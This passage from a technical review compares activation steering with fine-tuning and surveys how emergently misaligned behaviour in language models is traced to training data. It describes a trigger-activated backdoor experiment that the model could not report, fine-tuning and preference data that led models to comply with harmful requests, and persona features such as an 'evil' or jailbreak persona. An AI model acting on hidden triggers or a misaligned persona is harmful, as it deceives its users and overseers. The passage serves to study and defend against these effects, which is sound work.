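where $\bar{x}$ is the average input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. A fixed vector is a good substitute for a weight change that responds mainly to what the inputs have in common.

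*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* measures how fine-tuning on insecure code shifts a Qwen model's activations and averages that shift over the training prompts. Adding the average shift to the original model's activations made it comply with harmful requests more often than the fine-tuned model did, with less irrelevant code in its answers. The average shift therefore seems to produce much of the broad effect of fine-tuning. But the main experiments added it at three times its measured size, so they did not reconstruct the fine-tuned model.

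### Rank-one adapters

A rank-one adapter is halfway between a fixed vector and a general weight change. Its two matrices are single vectors, $A$ and $B$, and

$$\Delta W x = BA^\top x = (A \cdot x)\,B.$$

The adapter always adds a multiple of $B$, but the coefficient, $A \cdot x$, varies from token to token and can be negative. The matrix in the example above is a rank-one adapter with $A = (0, 1)$ and $B = (1, 0)$. If $A \cdot x$ were the same for every token, the adapter would be a steering vector.

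Adapters of higher rank can come close to this case. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option in scenarios that never labelled it as risky, and could afterwards describe itself as risk-seeking. The researchers recorded the vector the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was using a single direction out of a possible 64. This measure doesn't depend on the vectors' sign or length, so the result shows that the adapter acted like a rank-one adapter, but not that it added a constant vector.

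They tested the stronger claim by extracting the direction and adding it at a fixed strength. On a task where the model had to describe a function it had seen only through examples, this worked in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter. A vector trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one, which involved a backdoor.

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, made the model follow this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Later layers can combine the vector with information from the trigger, so a fixed vector can have a conditional effect. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at the last token (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it draws on),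 the trigger stopped working. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

In emergent misalignment, the varying strengths seem to matter. Researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice using nine rank-one adapters, then trained classifiers on the nine values of $A \cdot x$. Two adapters distinguished medical from non-medical misaligned answers, and six others distinguished misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model both a general tendency and something specific to medicine, and a single fixed vector would have merged the two.

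### How closely steering can imitate fine-tuning

Each transformer layer (or "block") adds the outputs of an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the running total of activations. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask where in the block a change in activations can best replace a change in weights. A simple MLP computes $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. For small changes, fine-tuning it and steering its input have the effects

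$$\Delta y_{\text{tune}} \approx \Delta W_2\,\phi(W_1 h) + W_2 D\,\Delta W_1 h, \qquad \Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2 D\,W_1 \Delta h,$$

where $D$ contains the slopes of $\phi$ at $W_1 h$. Steering the input can imitate the change to $W_1$, but has no direct counterpart to the change in $W_2$. Steering after the MLP can supply both.

Adila and colleagues get the best results by intervening one step later, after the block has added the MLP's output to the running total. For a fixed vector $v$ this makes no difference, because adding it before or after the sum gives the same result. It matters for adapters that compute what to add from their input, because an adapter on the MLP's output doesn't receive the running total as input. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the block's total output.

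They placed a small adapter after every block and trained the adapters on six tasks, including arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. In each of four models, average accuracy was within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. The largest shortfall on a single task was 3.1 points. When they trained fixed vectors instead, the average shortfall was between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and one model lost 11.8 points on a task with long nested lists. Letting the change in activations depend on the input therefore improves accuracy by a few points on average, and by much more on some tasks.

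Equal accuracy doesn't imply that the two methods changed the model in the same way. Adila and colleagues give an example in which a block computes $x + F(x)$. Retraining the output weights of $F$ can rescale $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ alone, while a linear adapter after the block can only rescale the sum. Let $F(x)$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so that the block maps $-1$ to $-1$ and $1$ to $2$. Fine-tuning can change the second output to 1 without affecting the first, and the adapter can double both outputs, but neither can make the other's change. The benchmarks measured performance on the trained tasks and did not cover wider side effects, which are what an explanation of emergent misalignment has to account for.

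Xu and colleagues compared weight changes, low-rank adapters and steering vectors at the same layer of two models. On a test of psychopathic traits, where the unmodified models scored 50%, ordinary training of any of the three raised the score to at least 97%. A steering vector computed without training, as the difference in mean activations between two sets of texts, reached only 53% and 55%. A fixed vector was therefore almost sufficient for this task if it was trained, but the difference of means was not. Increasing the strength of any of the three changes also made the output less coherent or less relevant, so a fair comparison needs to hold coherence constant.

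### Different directions for the same behaviour

If training on different kinds of bad advice strengthened the same direction, ablating the direction found in one model should also reduce misalignment in the others. The researchers who studied the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found that it did. In the medical model with nine adapters, they computed the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating one such direction reduced the misalignment rate from 11.25% to 1%. They then ablated a direction from this model in a version fine-tuned on dangerous extreme-sports advice with 336 higher-rank adapters, and the rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

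They also produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. Its direction $B$ and the difference of means at the same layer both cause misalignment, even though the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

Steering vectors aren't unique, so $v$ and $B$ may share a small useful part and differ only in parts that have no effect. For example, suppose $v = (1, 5, 0)$, $B = (1, 0, 5)$, and later layers use only the first entry. The two vectors have the same effect, but their cosine similarity is $1/26$, or about 0.04.

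The experiments suggest that this is part of the answer. Removing the difference-of-means component from $B$ reduced misalignment by 30%, so the two vectors share a component that affects misalignment. In the three-number example, the same removal would weaken the effect by only 4%. If the effect is linear, a 30% reduction would require the difference of means to be about 7.5 times as potent as $B$ per unit length. Alternatively, the effect may not be linear, and a slightly weaker push may be enough to change many answers.

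Ablating the direction from the activations at that layer, instead of from $B$, reduced misalignment by 76%. This also removes whatever the original model had along that direction, so it can block a behaviour that training triggered in another way. The two vectors' effects became more alike in later layers, where the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that for random vectors.

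The successful transfer therefore shows that misalignment in both models depends on the ablated direction, but not that both training runs pushed along it. Even with the same data and model, training may not produce the same direction each time. Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a vector for one function with five random seeds and got vectors with low similarity to each other.

It is therefore more accurate to speak of a direction that produces misalignment, or one whose removal reduces it, in a given model at a given layer than to call one particular vector "the representation of misalignment". Two such directions may be nearly perpendicular and still belong to the same mechanism, so transferring an intervention between models or comparing their later activations is a better test for a shared mechanism than comparing the vectors.

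The choice of direction also affects which training data a vector filter identifies as responsible. In the three-number example, a training text with the activation $(0, 1, 0)$ scores 5 with a filter that uses $v$ and 0 with one that uses $B$, although the two vectors steer the model identically.

### STRIDE

If a change in activations can imitate training on some data, it might be possible to estimate the effect of that data without a training run. This is the idea behind STRIDE, the attribution method of Dagli and colleagues. It has four steps:

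1. Assign each of the $n$ training examples to several of $K$ overlapping subsets. Record the assignments in a matrix $M$, where $M_{ki}$ is 1 if subset $k$ contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Freeze the trained model and fit a "steering operator" for each subset. The operator compresses the activation at a late layer to 32 numbers and converts them into a shift. All operators share the compression, but each has its own conversion.
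3. Run a query through the model with each operator in turn, and record the drop in loss as $y_k$.
4. Find a score $w_i$ for every training example that explains these drops, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

Three terms determine how the operators are fitted. The first rewards an operator for making the text in its own subset more likely, the second penalises changes to the model's predictions on other examples, and the third encourages effects that add up across examples.

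The last step has far more unknowns than measurements. The largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets. The penalty on $\lVert w \rVert_1$ resolves this by favouring solutions in which most scores are zero, which assumes that only a few examples matter for any one query.

Suppose there are four subsets and six examples, with each example in a different pair of subsets. If the query's loss drops by 0.5 for subsets 1 and 3 and doesn't change for the others, the simplest explanation is that the example in subsets 1 and 3 has a score of 0.5. If instead two examples each have a score of 0.5, one in subsets 1 and 2 and the other in subsets 3 and 4, the loss drops by 0.5 for all four subsets. But one example in subsets 1 and 3 and another in subsets 2 and 4 would give the same result, so we can't determine from the measurements which two examples are responsible.

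Emergent misalignment is likely to cause this problem on a much larger scale, because thousands of pieces of bad advice are nearly interchangeable. Even in Dagli and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the typical query had between 16,732 and 80,672 examples with non-zero scores, compared with 53 to 56 in pretraining. They recovered the fine-tuning scores from at most 100 subsets, and their mathematical guarantee of exact recovery doesn't cover such cases.

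STRIDE's linear datamodeling scores in pretraining were between 0.158 and 0.179 for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, slightly above AirRep's on the three smaller models. STRIDE was also much faster, taking 9.9 hours on one graphics processor for the largest model. About nine of those hours went to fitting the operators, which can be reused for new queries. Dagli and colleagues estimated 116 hours for AirRep and 52 for LoGRA by extrapolating from partial runs.

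Dagli and colleagues describe STRIDE as having a strong causal grounding because its operators are fitted to the responses of models retrained on subsets. But they say in their method section that fitting requires no retrained models, and the formulas are consistent with this. Each operator is trained to make the text in its subset more likely under a model that has already trained on that text. Dagli and colleagues want to estimate the effect of removing the subset and retraining, but applying an operator is closer to giving the subset extra weight in the finished model, and only through a small change at a late layer. If an operator helps with a query, the same shift in activations helps with both the subset and the query, possibly because they share a topic or format.

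The operators' additive behaviour isn't evidence about training either, because the fitting procedure rewards it. Without that reward, the datamodeling scores fell to between 0.086 and 0.108.

The causal reading therefore depends on how well the scores predict the effects of real training. The datamodeling scores do use retrained models, and they show a weak relationship. On small image classifiers, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining generally had a larger effect than removing random ones. For language models, Dagli and colleagues compared the change in the query's log-probability per token after one training step on the highest-scoring examples with the change after one step on random examples. The differences were tiny, between −0.0125 and 0.0055, and ten of the twelve were negative. They count negative values as successes, but by their own definition a negative value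 means that the selected examples helped less than the random ones.

In another experiment, Dagli and colleagues created a known cause by adding 100 copies of certain mathematics problems to a small model's fine-tuning data. The model then solved 82–90% of those problems but only about a tenth of the others. STRIDE placed the copied problem among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores in 32.6% of cases, compared with 62.1% for LoGRA, which uses gradients. The 32.6% overstates STRIDE's accuracy, because its lowest scores are all zero. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 74.2%, so STRIDE finds some copies that LoGRA misses. STRIDE's scores are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to test by retraining than for predicting the result.

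## Do the two approaches select the same examples?

A ranking of training examples by influence and a ranking by a direction in the model's internal representations can agree in three ways. Their scores can correlate across the whole dataset, the same examples can rank highest, or removing either ranking's top examples from the training data can change the model by the same amount.

Two rankings can agree by one measure and disagree by another. Suppose one ranking of 100 examples is identical to another, except that the top ten have swapped places, in order, with the next ten. The rank correlation is 0.99, but the two top tens have no examples in common. Now suppose two rankings have the same top ten in the same order, but the other ninety are in unrelated orders. The rank correlation is only about 0.27, but a developer deleting the top ten examples would delete the same ones using either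 ranking.

If both approaches select the same top ten examples, deleting either set has the same effect. Deleting either set can also have the same effect when the two don't overlap, because the examples may be interchangeable. This seems to be true of much of the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied.

### Four half-harmful datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the same data: an ordinary influence function, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each with equal numbers of good and bad answers. The bad answers were extreme opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code, or incorrect school arithmetic. A judge model then scored two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, from 0 to 100. For each ranking, they removed examples from the top or the bottom, retrained the model and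 measured the trait again.

| Model and trait | What happened after retraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection difference and the vector filter beat the influence function on opinions and medical advice, but not on arithmetic. |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and projection difference beat the influence function on all four. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
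| Llama, both traits | The three methods that use a direction beat the influence function. The vector filter did especially well for sycophancy on opinions and medical advice. Insecure code caused no misalignment. |

Training on a small, highly ranked part of the data could make Qwen more "evil" than training on all of it. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with a selected subset. But half of the full dataset was harmless, so a method that could only tell bad answers from good ones would also raise the score by leaving out the good ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the methods can find harmful examples than that they can identify which of those matter most.

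The methods differed most clearly on the arithmetic dataset. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the flawed answers. Projection difference could work where the vector filter failed, but it was less reliable than the influence function. Concept Influence did well on the same dataset using the same kind of direction, so the direction was good enough to find the harmful examples, and the failure came from the simpler scoring method.

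Kowal and colleagues also correlated the scores. The two methods that use gradients over the weights, the influence function and Concept Influence, correlated moderately (0.37 to 0.45), except on medical advice, where the correlation was lower. The three methods that use a direction almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the two gradient-free methods did with the influence function. The choice of target (a direction or a particular answer) therefore seems to affect the scores at least as much as whether a method uses gradients.

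The researchers conclude from these correlations that the two families measure fundamentally different notions of influence. However, Concept Influence belongs to both families, so they aren't fully separate. The gradient-free methods also used the original model, while the gradient-based ones used the fine-tuned model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

When half the data is harmful, two methods that both rank every bad answer above every good one have a rank correlation of about 0.75, even if they order the answers within each half in unrelated ways. Their correlation can't fall below 0.5, which is its value when their orders within each half are exactly opposite. If the reported figures are rank correlations, at least one of the two gradient-based methods ranked some good answers above bad ones.

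A further experiment suggests where the influence function goes wrong. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by the SAE features it activated, then added up each group's influence on one of Qwen's answers. The answer recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The influence function gave the most weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave more weight to groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. When the researchers removed whole groups and retrained, selecting them by Concept Influence again had the stronger effect on the "evil" score. The difference was largest when they removed 25% to 80% of the data.

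### Selecting ordinary training data

The same researchers tested the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of human-written assistant conversations, about 2–3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a multi-turn instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

They then ranked the conversations and trained only on the safest ones. With the vector filter, training on the safest 5% gave a capability score of 67, the same as the full dataset, and an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method at any size. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the influence function on very small subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

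The practical result is impressive, because the vector filter takes about a twentieth as long as either gradient-based method. But an "evil" score of 2.3 out of 100 is already low, and training on less data tends to keep it low whichever examples are selected. Comparing the filter with other rankings at the same dataset size is therefore more informative than comparing it with the full dataset. The filter also had an easier task here than with the flawed arithmetic, because toxic conversations usually show the trait openly.

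### Preference data that taught compliance

In the first set of experiments, half of each dataset was harmful by design. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unintended behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during preference training. Before this stage, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

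To find a direction for this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 harmful requests written by another language model. They added formatting instructions and sampled answers from OLMo 2 before and after preference training. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the later model complied, and it did so only when the formatting instruction was present.

They then fed both models' answers to the earlier model and averaged its activations over the tokens. Writing $\bar a(x, y)$ for this average, the direction is

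$$u = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\Big[\bar a\big(x_j, y_j^{\text{after}}\big) - \bar a\big(x_j, y_j^{\text{before}}\big)\Big].$$

As a check, they added this vector to the earlier model's activations at layer 20. The model complied much more often with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with those that didn't. The vector therefore reproduced both the behaviour and its dependence on a formatting instruction. A vector for compliance in general would not have reproduced that dependence.

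Each example in the preference data has an accepted answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its score is the cosine similarity between $u$ and the difference between the activations on those two answers:

$$s_m = \cos\Big(u,\ \bar a\big(x_m, y_m^+\big) - \bar a\big(x_m, y_m^-\big)\Big).$$

This resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. It suits preference training, where the loss depends on the contrast between the two answers. The cosine ignores the size of the difference, so two slightly different answers can score as highly as two very different ones.

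Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs in this way. One pair near the top had a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, with the poem as the accepted answer and a refusal as the rejected one. Many of the other top pairs were explicit or crude requests with detailed instructions on style. The pairs at the bottom had the opposite pattern. In one, the accepted answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse, sometimes on quite similar requests.

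The way the dataset was built helps explain this. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. So when GPT-4o gave a compliant answer the highest grade, a refusal could become the rejected answer.

They then changed the data and repeated preference training from the same starting point. On 120 prompts from real conversations, the results were:

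| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Drop every pair that uses an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

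At the start of preference training, swapping the two answers in a pair exactly reverses its gradient. If the pairs' effects added up, swapping would have about twice the effect of deletion, enough to eliminate the behaviour. The actual improvement was 15 percentage points, so the size of deletion's effect was a poor predictor of swapping's.

The 84% figure doesn't show that choosing source models is more precise than choosing pairs. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, whereas dropping the top 30,000 pairs removes 8%. The result also depended on how the four models were chosen. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs using two versions of their probe and two versions of a language-model judge, then looked for models whose accepted answers appeared unusually often among the top 3,000. Each ranking led to a different set of four models. The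 most effective set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 behaviour differences separately and kept the best match.

### Comparison with gradients and a judge

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the deletion and swapping experiments with two other rankings. One came from LESS, the gradient-based method, which they adapted to preference training. For the other, they had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference.

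Deleting the 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe reduced harmful answers more than deleting the same number chosen by LESS or the judge. In the smallest deletion, of 3,000 pairs (less than 1% of the data), LESS and the judge both did better than the probe. This suggests that the probe was worse at identifying the few most important pairs but remained useful further down the ranking. With so few pairs deleted, chance differences between training runs could also have contributed to the result.

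The comparison can't be generalised to all gradient-based methods. LESS computed its gradients in an adapter trained on a random 5% of the preference data, and that adapter may have learned the behaviour differently from the full model. LESS also used compressed gradients, whereas Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC, a different approximation. The judge, GPT-5-mini, may have had an advantage because it also graded the final models' answers.

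Ranking the full dataset on one high-end graphics processor took about 12 hours with the probe, at a cost of roughly \$30, and 128 hours with LESS, at roughly \$320. The judge cost \$500. These figures leave out the work of building the probe, which involved sampling 100 answers per prompt from two models, with and without the formatting instruction. For the 8,000 prompts, that comes to 3.2 million answers, and GPT-5-mini had to score every answer. LESS used the same 150 prompts as the probe, so leaving out this work doesn't favour the probe over LESS. The judge used none of these prompts and needed only a short description of what to rate.

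A later study suggests that OLMo 2 wasn't unusual. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), researchers passed two other preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, through models whose internal concepts they had already interpreted. Training on either dataset made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced part of this effect in Dolci to pairs in which the accepted answer went along with a fictional excuse for a harmful request. Their method predicted which behaviours training would strengthen or weaken with an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation. That is a strong result, but it concerns whole behaviours, and a method could accurately predict a dataset's total effect while misjudging individual pairs.

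### Finding bad examples and finding influential ones

A ranking that identifies harmful examples very well can still be a poor guide to which ones to remove. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without access to the model they were studying. When all the career advice was bad, removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, whereas removing the 20% that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered it by about 5 percentage points.

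In a second experiment, half the advice was good. WildGuard ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. This may be because some bad advice contributes little to misalignment, so failing to remove it has little effect.

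Paulo and colleagues also report that scores from EK-FAC and related methods depend on the particular fine-tuned model. Scores from repeated training runs of the same model correlated between 0.75 and 0.85, and two different attribution methods can't reasonably be expected to agree much better than that. Between different models, most correlations were from 0.3 to 0.6 for car-maintenance advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice.

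But removing examples from OLMo 3's training data based on other models' scores still often affected misalignment in the expected direction. The gap between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo 3's own scores. Another model's scores can therefore be useful even when they correlate only modestly with OLMo 3's own across the whole dataset.

### Correlation and pairwise agreement

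Schoenegger and Roth similarly distinguish correlation over a whole ranking from agreement on which of two documents matters more. For each test example, they sampled 2,000 random pairs of training documents and fitted a logistic regression that used the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which one another method would rank higher. Its accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only when one method compared words and the other used a separate text-embedding model.

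Some pairs of methods, including plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-based influence function, had almost no rank correlation but predicted each other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that one method in such a pair might replace the other, and that this could explain why methods with weakly correlated rankings sometimes perform similarly in practice.

The arithmetic suggests a less encouraging explanation. Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures they used, is

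$$\tau = 2P - 1,$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. If $\tau$ is near zero, then $P$ is near one half, and the methods don't agree on pairs either. The regression can still score well because it fits a separate weight for each test example, and this weight can be negative. A perfectly reversed ranking would be perfectly predictable. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore implies that the two methods mostly agree on some test examples and mostly disagree on others. To substitute one for the other, a developer would have to know in advance which rankings to reverse.

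The two approaches also showed limited agreement on the top-ranked examples. Schoenegger and Roth compared the five nearest training examples under several methods for Olmo 3 7B. Gradients and final-layer activations shared at most two of the five for any test example on mathematics problems, and at most three on a fact-tracing dataset. In the mathematics example where the two methods differed most, the neighbours chosen from gradients broke the problem into smaller steps, as the test example did, while those chosen from activations didn't. The researchers inspected only the best and worst case for each pair of methods on each dataset, so these examples only illustrate the disagreement.

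*LoRIF* comes closer to testing the effect of training by briefly fine-tuning GPT-2 on the examples that rank highest for a query and measuring how much the query's loss changes. Methods that better predicted the results of retraining on random subsets also tended to find examples with a larger effect in this test. Similarity between activations departed most from this pattern. According to the paper, this is likely because similar activations don't identify the examples that would change the weights most.

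### What predicts agreement

The Qwen results for the "evil" trait suggest that the best predictor of agreement between the two approaches in these experiments is how closely the training data resembles the test prompts. The match was also close in the OLMo 2 case, where many of the highest-ranked pairs combined an objectionable request with detailed formatting instructions, as the test prompts did. When the match is close, a text that shows the behaviour is also likely to teach it, so searching for texts that show it tends to find texts that teach it as well.

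Methods that agree on the effect of retraining may still score examples differently. The gradient-free methods worked well for the "evil" trait on the medical advice dataset, among others, but the influence function and Concept Influence correlated least on that dataset. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that simple methods will perform better. Yu and colleagues point out that keyword search finds supporting documents better than gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and worse on others.

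### What a disagreement can mean

The two rankings may disagree because the direction reflects the subject or style of the texts used to find it, or because it represents the behaviour without affecting what the model writes. Steering with the direction is a useful check, especially when the behaviour is supposed to occur only under a certain condition. If Xiao and Aranguri's vector had made OLMo 2 comply with every harmful request, there would have been good reason to distrust a ranking based on it.

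The influence estimate may instead be wrong, either because it reflects incidental details of the test answer, as with the revenge answer, or because it relies on a poor approximation to the curvature. Comparing scores from two training runs shows how much of a ranking is noise. Using several test answers, or a direction as the target, shows how much the ranking depends on the particular answer. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and Luo and colleagues note that several studies of language models have found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of deleting or reweighting training examples.

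Both rankings may also be correct. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the training data it represents most similarly to its output. The paper states that this similarity is not causation and makes no claim about what would happen after retraining. Such a search can correctly find medical answers that resemble a malicious reply, while an influence function correctly finds different answers that did more to make the model malicious.

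Retraining without each ranking's top examples can show which ranking better identifies the examples to remove, but only if at least one of the removals changes the behaviour. That may not happen, since Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering often had very little effect on a range of OLMo behaviours.

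## Where an internal mechanism comes from

GPT-4o had the toxic-persona direction before anyone fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, so the direction must have formed earlier in training, from other data.

### Activating documents and causing documents

Researchers looking for the source of a feature in the training data can ask which documents activate it most, or which documents caused the model to have it. Answering the first question requires only a forward pass on each document, which means running the finished model without training it. The score of a document $y$, $Z_i(y)$, is the average coefficient of SAE feature $i$ over the document's tokens.

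The second question concerns a training run that didn't happen. Let $C$ be the pretraining corpus, $T(C)$ the weights that training on it produces, and $m(\theta)$ a measure of how fully a model has developed the feature. The effect of a set of documents $S$ is then

$$m\big(T(C)\big) - m\big(T(C \setminus S)\big).$$

A novel about a cruel villain may strongly activate a villain feature, but it can't have caused the feature if it came out after training ended. Conversely, a text can help build a mechanism that is barely active on that text.

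The measure $m$ is itself hard to define. An SAE feature is a direction in one model's activations, and a model retrained from scratch on different data may represent the same concept along a different direction. Attention heads are easier to compare because researchers can recognise them in any model by what they do.

### Persona features in four models

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of persona features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. To first find the features that matter for emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same domain (medicine, law or security), then ran both versions on the same 44 prompts. A feature's shift is the difference between its average coefficients in the two versions. Using the good-advice version as the reference cancels the changes that any medical or legal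 training would cause.

Most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to misalignment and responded to things like the structure of a prompt. But in all four models, some detected sarcasm, manipulation, role-play or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Those that decreased included features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

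The researchers chose 126 candidate features by reading their descriptions, and steered well-behaved models with each. Twenty-five caused misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest, in Gemma 3, responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored persona. Steering with it made 62.08% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In Qwen, the strongest feature reached 16.25%, less than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same top 200 almost never worked, so steering with just any feature that fine-tuning had raised doesn't produce the effect.

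The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by size of shift in every domain, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 10.42%. Steering with a feature for megalomaniacal declarations, which ranked between 74th and 330th, produced a rate of 35.88%.

Subtracting the features that produced the most misalignment when added didn't always reduce it the most. One Gemma 3 feature responds to science fiction about artificial intelligence and space colonies. Adding it gave a misalignment rate of only 4.38%, but subtracting it from the medical model lowered the rate from 35% to 4.17%. Subtracting the "evil" persona feature, which produced much more misalignment when added, lowered the rate to 5.42%. Adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed could also reduce misalignment. In Llama, adding a feature for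 statements about being an assistant cut the medical model's rate from 22.92% to 1.67%.

### From features to web documents

Vetter and colleagues then took one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, from the open corpus used to train Olmo 3 and ranked them by $Z_i$ for 23 of the features. For Gemma 3, one pass through the documents took about eight days.

The top documents for several features described villains, often on fan sites, or dealt with domination and coercive control. Some were first-person accounts of abuse, so a text can strongly activate a domination feature without endorsing domination. Sarcasm features responded more to style than to subject, and their top documents covered many topics.

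As a check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of them its increase ranked among the 200 largest. This is evidence that training on the documents can strengthen the feature, not only that the documents activate it. But the model already had the feature, so the result doesn't establish that similar documents formed it. Fine-tuning a chat model on any raw web text might also weaken its assistant persona and raise some of these features, so a comparison with fine-tuning on random documents would make the result more informative.

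A stronger test is whether the documents cause misalignment. For three features, Vetter and colleagues filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000 and turned them into training examples in two ways. In the human-written version, one language model wrote a question to fit each document, and another removed web artefacts from the text while preserving its content and tone. In the synthetic version, a model used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. These are the results for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate:

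| Training examples | Source documents | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Selected by the feature | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written | Random | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic | Selected by the feature | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic | Random | 3.96% | 8.75% |

Human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models tested. With a lower learning rate and 500 documents, Gemma 3 stayed coherent, but only 0.83% of its answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs were much more effective at producing coherent misalignment, even across models. Pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature raised Gemma 2's misalignment rate to as much as 10.83%, compared with 7.08% for pairs derived from Gemma 2's own feature.

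Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the synthetic pairs worked because of their question-and-answer format or because a language model had phrased them. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, so the examples would only need to point to an existing persona. This would explain how a few thousand examples can have such a broad effect, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

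The comparison between selected and random documents is also weaker than it looks in the table. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with selected documents. But each setting had only one training run, and only one of the four differences was statistically significant by itself. The selected documents had also passed a language-model filter for misaligned content. The random ones apparently had not, since the researchers drew 1,100 and used them all. The filter may therefore explain some of the difference that Vetter and colleagues attribute to the feature.

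The researchers acknowledge two limits of the document ranking. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so the million documents are a proxy, and any of them may not have been in a model's training set. The ranking is also correlational. A direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which required more computing power than the researchers had.

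### When persona directions form

Olmo 3's public checkpoints make it possible to find when in training a direction appeared, which narrows down the data that could have formed it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 of these checkpoints. At each one, they had the model continue passages about a character described as either harmful or harmless, and computed a direction for "evil" as a difference of means. They did the same for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

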